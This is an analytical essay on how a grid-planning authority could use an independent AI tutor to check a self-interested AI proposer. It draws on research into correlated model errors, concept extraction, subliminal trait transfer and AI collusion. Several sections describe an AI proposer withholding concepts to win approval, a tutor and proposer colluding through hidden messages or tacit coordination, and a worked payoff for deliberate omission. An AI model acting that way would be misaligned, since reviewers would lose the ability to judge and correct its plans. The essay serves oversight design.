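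Fortuna and Bertalanič also tried teams of identical copies. Averaging the answers of 30 copies typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. Letting copies debate reduced their disagreement by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. So if an authority runs several copies of one tutor and they agree on a lesson, that is almost no evidence that the lesson is right.

Changing the form in which a model writes its answers can make its errors a little less alike. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports a test in which models turned programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if they used the same formal language and 21.9% if they used different ones. On a second set of tasks, the figure fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. An authority with access to only one suitable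 model could ask it for one lesson in words and another in equations, but this wouldn't supply a concept that the model lacks.

### Measuring shared errors without an answer key

Using the formula requires knowing which claims are false, and for a new kind of grid, perhaps nobody knows. As a partial solution, Gorbett and colleagues propose asking both models about pairs of claims in which exactly one claim must be true.

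For instance, the authority could ask the tutor and the proposer separately whether they accept the claims "Grid A lets disturbances spread further than grid B" and "Grid A does not let disturbances spread further than grid B". A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, so it must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the authority can tell this without knowing anything about the grids. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is a minimum for the rate of false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues call this minimum the consistency floor.

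Suppose that on 100 such pairs, both models accept the false claim in ten, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The floor is 6%, while the actual rate of false agreement is 10%. The floor misses the other four pairs because at least one model answered consistently in each. In the experiments, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, the floor detected 30% to 78% of the errors that models shared in their answers, depending on the dataset. It detected as little as 5% of the errors that probes shared, because the probes had learned to give consistent answers. A low floor is therefore weak evidence of independence, especially for well-trained models that seldom contradict themselves.

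### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

An authority wants a tutor that is both strong and different from the proposer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that these two qualities tend to conflict. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

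In the larger collection, sharing a developer raised two models' rate of matching wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an underlying architecture raised it by 7.6. In the smaller one, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. The estimates imply that agreement would be about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

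A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An authority that chose a tutor by developer would have counted the two models as independent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, confirmed the trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

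similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

One study sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes resembled one another. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and using a different architecture didn't seem to be enough to avoid it.

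Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Even after accounting for accuracy, they found that all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%, when both answered the same questions as multiple choice. An authority therefore shouldn't let the proposer, or a close relative of it, assess candidates for tutor.

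Grid plans also depend on forecasts, such as how much electricity people will use in ten years. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. These models are well behind current ones, so the exact figure may no longer hold.

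Some correlation between forecasters' errors is unavoidable. If two sensible forecasters both put the chance of a severe storm at 30% and the storm comes, both are 70 points too low. But Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so unpredictable events probably don't account for most of the overlap between the models' errors. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

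### How many votes a panel is worth

If one outsider adds little, an authority might try a whole panel of tutors. The effective number of votes shows how much a panel adds. It is the number of fully independent voters who would provide as much information as the panel does. For *k* voters whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

Kohli's nine models came from seven developers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The nine models were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

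On 1,000 pairs of sentences, a majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.93 independent votes.

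The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of questions.

For a proposer and one tutor, the formula gives 1.47 effective votes at a correlation of 0.36 and 1.59 at 0.26. Choosing a tutor from another family therefore adds roughly a tenth of a vote.

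### Programmers who worked separately

Engineers hoped for similar independence between programs long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the programs decides the output. The method is very reliable if the programs fail independently, because two of them will then rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

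Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and the reported statistics imply that this would have happened about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from one university often failed on the same tests as programs from the other, so a common teacher can't explain the overlap.

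One of the shared faults resembles the problem with tutors. The programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer separately forgot one of the two cases. The specification was not the cause, yet their programs gave wrong answers to some of the same tests.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. The same could happen with AI tutors if developers correct the errors that other models flag, since no other model will flag an error that they all make.

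Proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that some of the critics had described the work inaccurately. Knight and Leveson say there that they never claimed the method was useless, only that it might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. They also warn that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. Still, the experiment shows that people with different training can overlook the same thing because the problem itself is hard, and an AI tutor from an unrelated developer could likewise overlook what the proposer overlooks.

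### From wrong claims to missing concepts

Nearly all of the AI studies compared models' answers to the same questions. A blind spot that the tutor and the proposer share would be harder to see, because neither would mention the missing concept. Reviewers would have no wrong claim to check and no disagreement to notice.

The formula still works if an error means overlooking a concept. If *p*₁ is the share of cases in which the proposer overlooks the most important concept, and *p*₂ is the share in which the tutor leaves it out, the formula gives the share in which both miss it. But these studies didn't measure the correlation between omissions, so an authority can't simply use 0.26.

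There is some evidence that models share omissions more than they share wrong choices. Chen gave models graduate-level science questions, first as multiple choice and then with the options removed. Of the same 79 questions, there were ten that every model got wrong without the options, but none that every model got wrong with them. Lucky guesses explain part of this difference, since one of many models will often pick the right option by chance. But the options also show a model answers it wouldn't have produced by itself, and a tutor that writes a lesson from scratch doesn't have that help.

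Adding tutors may not fill the gap. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17. That is about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models fail together, so an authority that uses several tutors has to count their joint omissions directly.

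Mistakes about a concept's importance matter less in teaching than in judging. If a tutor mentions spread but underrates it, the reviewers still learn the idea and can ask an engineer about it. To be useful, the tutor has to raise the concepts that the proposer overlooked or deliberately left out.

### A strong relative or a weaker outsider

Suppose the authority is choosing between a strong model from the proposer's family and a weaker model from an unrelated developer. It should first rule out any candidate with a stake in the verdict, since a test of errors won't reveal that stake. This will often exclude the model from the proposer's family, because its developer may profit from approvals.

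If both candidates remain, the authority can test them on past grid failures whose causes investigators have established. Cases from unpublished reports are preferable because the models' training data may include accounts of the famous blackouts. The authority asks the proposer to assess each grid's design without revealing what happened, and asks each candidate for a lesson on judging grids of that type. Engineers then record which models left out the concept that turned out to matter.

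Say the proposer overlooks the concept in 40 cases. The relative's lessons also leave it out in 17 of those cases, and the outsider's in 20. Those are roughly the proportions from the earlier calculation, with error rates of 10% and 20%. The relative looks slightly better, but a difference of three cases could easily be chance. If the outsider's lessons had left the concept out in only eight of the 40, the outsider would be the better choice for teaching what the proposer overlooks, even if its lessons were worse overall.

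The authority should also consider cases where the proposer did recognise the concept. To win approval, a proposer may keep quiet about a weakness it understands. Reviewers then depend on how much the tutor covers, whether or not its errors resemble the proposer's. A strong tutor has the advantage here, because a weak one that fills the proposer's gaps might still leave out many things that the proposer knows but doesn't disclose.

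When the two candidates score about the same, the one unrelated to the proposer is the safer choice. The test measures only mistakes, and a related model may also share the proposer's preferences or coordinate with it more easily. When the related model is clearly better and has no apparent stake, the authority can have it write the lessons and ask the unrelated model which subjects they leave out.

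An experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests that a weaker teacher can contribute in this way, although the students in it were AI models. They trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. After learning from the small model, the large model correctly answered 42% of the questions that the small model had got right and that the large model got wrong even after training on correct answers. Large models also gained more on tasks where their mistakes had differed most from the small model's. The outsider in the grid case will probably suggest some subjects that don't matter, and engineers will have to rule them out, but that is worth the time if one of its suggestions is how far disturbances spread.

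## Teaching concepts that only the proposer has

An independent tutor may notice what the proposer overlooks, but it can also lack a concept that the proposer has. Suppose only the proposer has ever thought about how far a disturbance spreads through a power grid. It submits a plan for a grid that settles slowly after a fault but keeps every disturbance within one district. Reviewers who judge grids only by how fast they settle will reject the plan, and the tutor can't correct them because it doesn't have the missing concept either.

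Here the proposer has a reason to share the concept, since reviewers need it to see what is good about the plan. In the original grid case, reviewers needed the same concept to see what was wrong with the plan, so a proposer that gains from approvals would have a reason to withhold it. Any method that relies on the proposer's cooperation will therefore tend to supply the concepts that favour its plans.

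### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

People can learn some concepts from a machine even when no person had them before. The most direct evidence is the AlphaZero study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so it could develop concepts that no human player has. The researchers looked for such concepts in its activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a position.

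They represented a concept as a vector *v*, a list with one weight for each activation. If *z* is the list of activations for a position, the concept's score there is

*v* · *z* = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + …

AlphaZero picks a move by searching through possible continuations, preferring one line of play and rejecting others. In *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Schut, Tomasev and colleagues solved for a vector that gives higher scores along the preferred line than along the rejected ones, while keeping the weights small so that most of them are zero. This procedure needs no human label for the concept. However, most of the many vectors it produces are no use to a chess player, and the researchers compared finding a useful one to looking for a needle in a haystack.

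The researchers used two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught by trying to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which did not yet find the right moves in positions that scored highly for the concept. The researchers trained this version on some of those positions to match the final version's choices, then tested it on others. They kept the concept only if the training also improved its moves in the test positions.

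The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on its own games and on human games, and extracted the main patterns from each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from each set of patterns. A concept counted as novel if they could rebuild it more accurately with the patterns from AlphaZero's games than with those from human games. This test compares the concept with what people play, which is not quite the same as what they know, because a grandmaster may understand an idea but seldom get to use it.

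Four grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. They first solved puzzles built from positions in which a concept scored highly, then studied such positions together with AlphaZero's own lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The lessons consisted of examples, with no explanation in words.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
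|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each attempted only 12 to 16 puzzles before the lesson and as many after it, so the fourth grandmaster's gain was one puzzle. If the lessons did nothing and scores were as likely to rise as to fall, all four would still rise one time in 16. The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in positions unrelated to the concepts. The improvement might partly reflect growing familiarity with AlphaZero's style, or easier puzzles in the last round. So the study makes it plausible that top experts can learn a machine's concepts from examples, but it can't show how much of the gain came from the concepts themselves.

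The scoring would also cause problems outside chess. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero plays better than any person and gains nothing when a grandmaster agrees with it. But if an authority scored its reviewers by how often they agreed with the proposer, reviewers who had learned to approve every plan the proposer submits would get top marks.

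### Reading concepts inside language models

Chess suits this method unusually well because a computer can generate as many good and bad moves as the researchers want. Even in chess, human concepts fit a strong model only partly. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tests a grandmaster-level model for human concepts such as control of the centre. Accuracy in detecting these concepts reached 85% in the model's early layers but was only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which are responsible for its superior play. If planning models are built the same way, existing words may be worst at describing the concepts that matter most to a plan.

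Researchers now have several tools that turn a language model's activations into words. One is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a version that more reliably identifies the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. The lens produces single words or fragments of words, so a concept that has no word would presumably appear, at best, as several loosely related words.

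A natural language autoencoder gives a fuller description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or understandable to people, but they did become more informative during training in all three Claude models tested.

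During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The auditors already had the concept of a test, so the audit is evidence only that the tool can help find a familiar thought that a model left unspoken. Conveying an idea that no reader has is harder. The translator also begins as a copy of the model it translates, so if an authority used one on the proposer, the translations could repeat some of the proposer's slant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, and an authority would need to do the same.

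Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, used to aim mainly for a complete account of how they work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An authority that reads only what such a proposer writes could miss the concept behind its plan. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

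Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, is less cautious. It argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, describing what each neuron responds to does not yet teach anyone how to judge a grid.

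### Four ways to pass on a concept

Extraction is one of four ways to get a concept across the separation between proposer and tutor. The four ways differ in how much knowledge they transfer and how much influence they give back to the proposer.

| Way | Knowledge that passes | Influence the proposer regains | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer lists topics | Names of subjects | Which subjects reviewers hear about | Usable now |
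| Researchers extract the concept from the proposer's activations | Examples, perhaps a rough description | Little over the choice of concept, some through translators copied from it | Tried in chess, experimental for language models |
| The tutor trains on the proposer's outputs | Potentially much of what the proposer can express | Its slants and preferences may pass along with the knowledge | Routine as a training method, but nobody can reliably filter out the traits |
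| The proposer teaches and the tutor criticises | Anything the proposer can explain | Choice of lesson, examples and wording, within limits set by the critic | Usable now, but only as good as the critic |

**A list of topics** takes the least work and gives the proposer the least influence over the lessons. The proposer submits subject headings with its plan, and the tutor writes the lessons without seeing the plan. This works when the tutor knows a concept but wouldn't have thought to teach it. It fails in the case that opened this section, because a tutor that doesn't know the concept of spread can't write a lesson about it from a heading. The authority should keep the headings short. "How far a disturbance travels" only names a topic, but "why a slow but local disturbance is safe" already gives part of the lesson. The list also gives the blinded tutor a hint about the plan, so the authority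 should mix in headings from its own engineers. Their headings may also cover a subject that the proposer preferred to leave out.

**Extraction** is the only one of the four that could, in principle, reveal a concept the proposer would rather withhold. The authority could use the teachability filter with its own tutor as the student. Researchers would show the tutor old grids on which the extracted concept scores high or low, then check whether it can sort grids it hasn't seen. AlphaZero's student was an earlier version of the same system, so an unrelated tutor may find it harder to learn from the examples.

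Applying the chess method to plans could identify the wrong concept, because the method finds whatever distinguishes the options an AI prefers from those it rejects. AlphaZero preferred moves that helped it win, but a proposer trained on approvals may prefer plans that reviewers like. Comparing its submitted plan with its discarded drafts could then yield the concept "looks safe to the panel" instead of "keeps disturbances local". The researchers would do better to compare grids that survived storms with grids that failed, and look for what separates them in the proposer's activations.

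When the proposer teaches the concept and a tutor criticizes the teaching, the reviewers get the fullest lesson, because it comes from the AI that understands the concept. The tutor can find faults without having invented the idea. It can check facts, notice that every worked example is a grid that did well, and ask for one that did badly. But the tutor first meets the concept in the same lesson as the reviewers, so it may absorb the proposer's framing too. In Barron and Fries's experiment, a rival account restrained self-interested advisers only when it explained the data well, and a tutor that has just learned the concept may struggle to produce such an account.

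The authority can limit the proposer's influence by choosing the examples itself. It draws 40 old grids at random and asks the proposer only to rate each one for spread. The tutor then builds the lesson from those ratings. The proposer still decides what "spread" means, but it can't fill the lesson with grids that resemble its own plan.

### What else a tutor learns from the proposer's outputs

Training the tutor on the proposer's answers is the easiest way to pass on a lot of knowledge. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make small models from large ones. The danger is trait transfer, in which a model picks up another model's preferences from outputs that never mention them. Below, the *source* is the model that produces the outputs and the *receiver* is the model trained on them.

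Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, which they call subliminal learning, and published it in *Nature* in 2026. In the basic experiment, researchers tell the source that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, and train the receiver on the rest. The receiver then becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal, although its training data contained no words.

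Cloud and colleagues attributed this to shared starting weights. A preference changes the source's weights slightly, and the change affects everything the source writes, including its numbers. When a receiver with the same starting weights learns to reproduce those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction, and so towards the preference. They proved a version of this under certain conditions, and found no transfer between models with different starting weights. If preferences could spread only between models with shared starting weights, an authority could let an independently trained tutor learn from the proposer without much worry.

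Nief, Fu and colleagues made the effect look even more fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026). LoRA is a training method that saves computation by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. Its "rank" controls how many it adds. One of their receivers, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a source that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights in the ordinary way.

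Transfer also depended on the instructions before the conversation. One receiver was trained with an opening line that introduced it as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when the same line came before the test question, and in 0.9% when the line introduced it as Qwen. A developer could apparently avoid transfer by training the whole model and then changing the opening instructions.

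Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict both of these comforting conclusions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced transfer in a small model while training all its weights. Using two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, they also found transfer between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures.

To detect weak effects, Tang and colleagues compared each receiver with controls trained on numbers from a source without the preference. They counted a run as an "exceedance" if the receiver gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column below shows how much higher the receiver's probability was than its matched control's.

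| What source and receiver have in common | Share of runs that were exceedances | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
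| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone can't explain the low rows. Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order had 5,010 exceedances, while randomly reshuffling the results produced more than 586 only 5% of the time. But the effect was usually tiny. The medians leave out every run that failed to beat the controls, so the typical rise across all runs must be even smaller. A few runs showed a much larger rise, up to 61.1 points even between those dissimilar Pythia models. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that it harmed the receiver's general language ability.

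Using unrelated models gave much less protection when the receiver learned from more than the source's finished text. In a second set of experiments, the receiver wrote the text itself, the source supplied its probability for every possible next word, and the receiver adjusted its own probabilities to match. A fondness for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, a source built from a different model transmitted the fondness more strongly than a source built from the receiver's own base model. An authority that trains an independent tutor on the proposer's probabilities may therefore lose much of the protection it gained by choosing an unrelated model. Training the tutor on a limited set of written answers looks safer.

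Filtering those answers will only partly help. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the source's lists with a random draw that preserved only how often each number came first in the source's answers. In Pythia models, the altered lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, so shuffling the data wouldn't have removed the preference. In OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%. Tang and colleagues also cite experiments by two other groups, led by Draganov and by Aden-Ali, in which preferences crossed between model families through ordinary text that had been filtered. Lessons are also ordinary text, and they can carry a preference in far more ways than lists of numbers can.

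The authority also can't rely on asking the tutor afterwards whether it shares the proposer's preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested receivers on 30 possible preferences at a time instead of one. A source that liked emerald could raise the receiver's liking for green more than its liking for emerald. In 678 of 900 comparisons, some other preference gained more than the source's own, and in 508 at least one closely related preference did. The source and receiver always started as the same model, so the pattern may differ for an independent tutor. Still, if the proposer favours large power stations, the authority should also check whether the tutor now favours long transmission lines or central control rooms.

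The authority could also look inside the tutor. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning had added. Their test cases included models with transferred traits. The authority could make the same comparison if it kept a copy of the tutor from before the tutor trained on the proposer's answers.

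All of this evidence comes from narrow tests. Most of the detailed work by Tang and colleagues used models with 160 million parameters, far smaller than any an authority would trust to teach, and the preferences tested were for animals, trees and colours. A leaning that affects how a model weighs evidence might transfer more or less easily than these preferences. The conflict over training methods is also unresolved, because Nief and colleagues used larger models that had already been trained to follow instructions, unlike the models Tang and colleagues used.

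None of the experiments had human learners either. A receiver adjusts its weights to reproduce the source's statistics, down to the frequency of single numbers, whereas human reviewers learn from what a lesson means. There is no evidence that reading a lesson could secretly give them the proposer's preferences about power stations. The more realistic danger is that the tutor acquires those preferences and passes them on openly, through the examples it picks and the risks it plays down.

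### Testing the concept on old grids

The authority can test a concept before teaching it, however the concept arrives. For example, engineers write down a definition of spread and use it to rate 40 old grids without looking at how those grids did in storms. If settling speed correctly predicts the outcome for 26 of the grids and spread does so for 34, spread is worth teaching, even if the proposer supplied it for selfish reasons. If spread does no better than settling speed, the reviewers can ignore it, or the authority can ask for a clearer definition and test that on different grids.

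The test needs a definition that people can apply without the proposer's help. If only the proposer can tell how far a disturbance will spread, the engineers would have to rely on its ratings. They could still check its ratings of old grids against the storm records, as long as the proposer had not already seen those records. But a good score on 40 old grids doesn't show that the proposer will rate its own plan honestly, because it has something to gain from that rating.

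A concept that passes may also be only one of several that matter, and the proposer may have kept another back. Extraction might reveal it, so an authority that accepts a concept from the proposer should put at least as much effort into extraction. If the plan still depends on something that only the proposer can judge, the authority can reject the plan or try it first in one district where a blackout would do little harm.

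## Whether the tutor and the proposer could collude

Even a tutor with no obvious stake and a different developer could collude with the proposer, meaning that the two act together towards an end the reviewers would reject. In the grid case, the proposer might submit a plan that lets disturbances spread far, while the tutor omits the concept of spread from its lessons so that nobody notices.

### Agreement, coordination and parallel conduct

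The most obvious way for the tutor and the proposer to collude is to agree on it through messages. The proposer could hide a request in the list of topics it submits, or in an odd phrase that reviewers copy into their questions. The authority can make this difficult by rewriting everything that passes between the two AIs, as the go-between does for a blinded tutor.

The tutor and the proposer could also coordinate without sending any messages for a go-between to intercept, if each can predict what the other will do. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that people often solve coordination problems by picking an option that stands out. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main train station. Suppose the tutor and the proposer both want large power stations and know that these tend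 to let disturbances spread. The proposer can submit a plan for large stations because it expects the tutor to leave out how disturbances spread, and the tutor can leave this out because it expects such a plan.

Parallel conduct needs even less. If both models prefer large power stations, the proposer may submit them whatever the tutor teaches, and the tutor may play down spread whoever wrote the plan. Neither has to know that the other exists. A tutor that was coordinating would have a reason to change its lesson if it learned that an unfamiliar AI had written the plan, but a tutor acting in parallel would not. Only a tutor with different aims prevents parallel conduct. (Two models that share an error can produce the same omission with no aim at all.)

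### Drexler's six conditions

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a self-interested superintelligent AI. He lists six conditions that help collusion, each with an opposite that hinders it. The last column of the table below applies them to one tutor and one proposer.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | One tutor and one proposer |
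|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Bad, since there are only two |
| A scheme that works even if some refuse | A scheme that fails unless everyone joins | Fairly good, since the proposer needs the tutor |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Good only if the authority finds an unrelated tutor |
| Free communication | A few controlled channels | Good with locked lessons or a careful go-between |
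| Repeated decisions that each can observe | A single decision, little visibility | Good if each plan gets a fresh tutor that never learns the verdict |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Ignorance of the circumstances that matter | Doubtful |

The pair does fairly well on refusals because an honest lesson on spread would ruin the scheme. But if the tutor goes along with it, there is no third participant to expose them. The score on common knowledge is doubtful because a public authority will presumably publish how it reviews plans, and later models may train on that text. Blinding the tutor to the plan can't hide the fact that another AI is proposing plans and trying to get them approved.

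Drexler argues that the conditions that make collusion harder take little extra effort, because developers have other reasons to want them. Using different proposers and critics gives better answers, and using a fixed model that doesn't remember earlier problems gives more stable ones. His argument holds for limits on the tutor's memory and channels. Diversity will probably take more effort, because models from different companies have turned out to make similar errors, although two models can share errors without sharing aims.

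The claim is also narrow. Drexler disputes the view that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude, and one workable arrangement would be enough to refute that. His argument gives an authority a reason to look for a good arrangement, but it doesn't assure the authority that its own tutor and proposer won't collude.

### Would capable systems find a way?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, gave Drexler the standard reply that it is hubris to think people can get 20 much smarter entities to betray one another when all of them would do better by cooperating. He also sketched how they could cooperate. Each AI simulates the range of other AIs it might be dealing with, and cooperates if it expects enough cooperation in return.

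The tutor and the proposer could collude even if they wanted different things. Say the proposer cares only about large power stations and the tutor only about long transmission lines. A plan with some of each is worth 0.5 to both, and a rejection is worth 0, so both gain from getting the plan approved. They would have nothing to gain by colluding only if every gain for one were an equal loss for the other. Yudkowsky doubts that developers could give AIs such exactly opposed aims with current training methods.

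Drexler answered that a general remark about smart entities isn't enough to rule out a promising approach, which would take something like a theorem. Drexler also rejected the remark's picture of intelligence, because a language model trained to predict text may perform a task at a superhuman level without being an agent with its own goals, and would then have no interests to bargain over. Even among copies of one model, limits on communication would prevent any coordination that depends on new information. Two copies might both be inclined to omit spread, but they couldn't agree to omit it only when a particular plan comes up.

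Yudkowsky granted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how they could protect the world from stronger systems built soon afterwards. The grid authority has a smaller problem, since its tutor only has to explain a subject to a panel. Another of Yudkowsky's objections favours a blinded tutor over a critic. AIs assigned to detect each other's deceptions have to think about minds and deception, and he would feel safer, though still not safe, with one AI that thinks only about a single engineering problem. A tutor that teaches how grids behave does not need to think about the proposer.

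David Dalrymple, another AI safety researcher, takes a position between the two. Dalrymple finds it convincing that people could make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this would take careful design and large ensembles of AIs. In an unconstrained game between two players, such as a debate between two AIs, Dalrymple expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the players become superintelligent. A single tutor and a single proposer are uncomfortably close to that case. But an authority can constrain them by locking the lessons and hiding the plan, whereas debaters have to hear each other.

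Dalrymple also prefers to use AI where its cleverness affects how quickly people get an answer but not whether the answer is right. Testing suggested concepts on old grids meets that condition, because a colluding AI could waste the engineers' time but couldn't make a useless concept pass the test.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the AIs want and how well they can predict each other. Under Yudkowsky's argument, a tutor has a reason to collude only if it cares about something the verdict affects. A tutor that values approval and rejection equally has nothing to gain from the proposer's plan. Removing the tutor's interest in the verdict could therefore protect the reviewers more than all six of Drexler's conditions, if the authority could be certain that it had succeeded.

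Prediction matters because omitting a concept is risky. Suppose a tutor that does care gains 1 point if it omits spread and the proposer has submitted a plan the tutor likes. It loses 3 points if there is no such plan and engineers notice the gap. With probability *p* that the proposer does its part, omission pays only if

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 > 0,

which means that *p* must be above 75%. A close relative of the proposer might become that confident by asking what it would do in the proposer's place. An unrelated tutor has less to go on, but a more capable one needs less, so the protection from using an unrelated model may shrink as models improve.

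The weak assumption in Drexler's argument is that developers can give AIs different aims and know that they have. Training the AIs on different data doesn't guarantee this. One model's preferences can pass to another through outputs that never mention those preferences, and two companies that reward their models for pleasing people may independently produce models that like getting approval.

### The price of silence

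Economists studied this kind of collusion long before AI systems could take part in it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes organisations with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent does the work, the supervisor observes it, and the principal has to rely on the supervisor's report. In the grid case, the authority is the principal, the tutor is the supervisor and the proposer is the agent. The match is loose because a tutor teaches people instead of reporting to them, but like a supervisor, it can withhold what they need to know.

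Tirole gives the example of an employer who can't judge the quality of a worker's parts. An engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the engineer earns a fixed wage and the two can't make side deals, the engineer has no reason to lie, and the employer can safely tie the worker's pay to the report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two do best if the engineer reports few faults and they share the worker's extra pay. The report then contains no information, and the employer might as well not hire an engineer.

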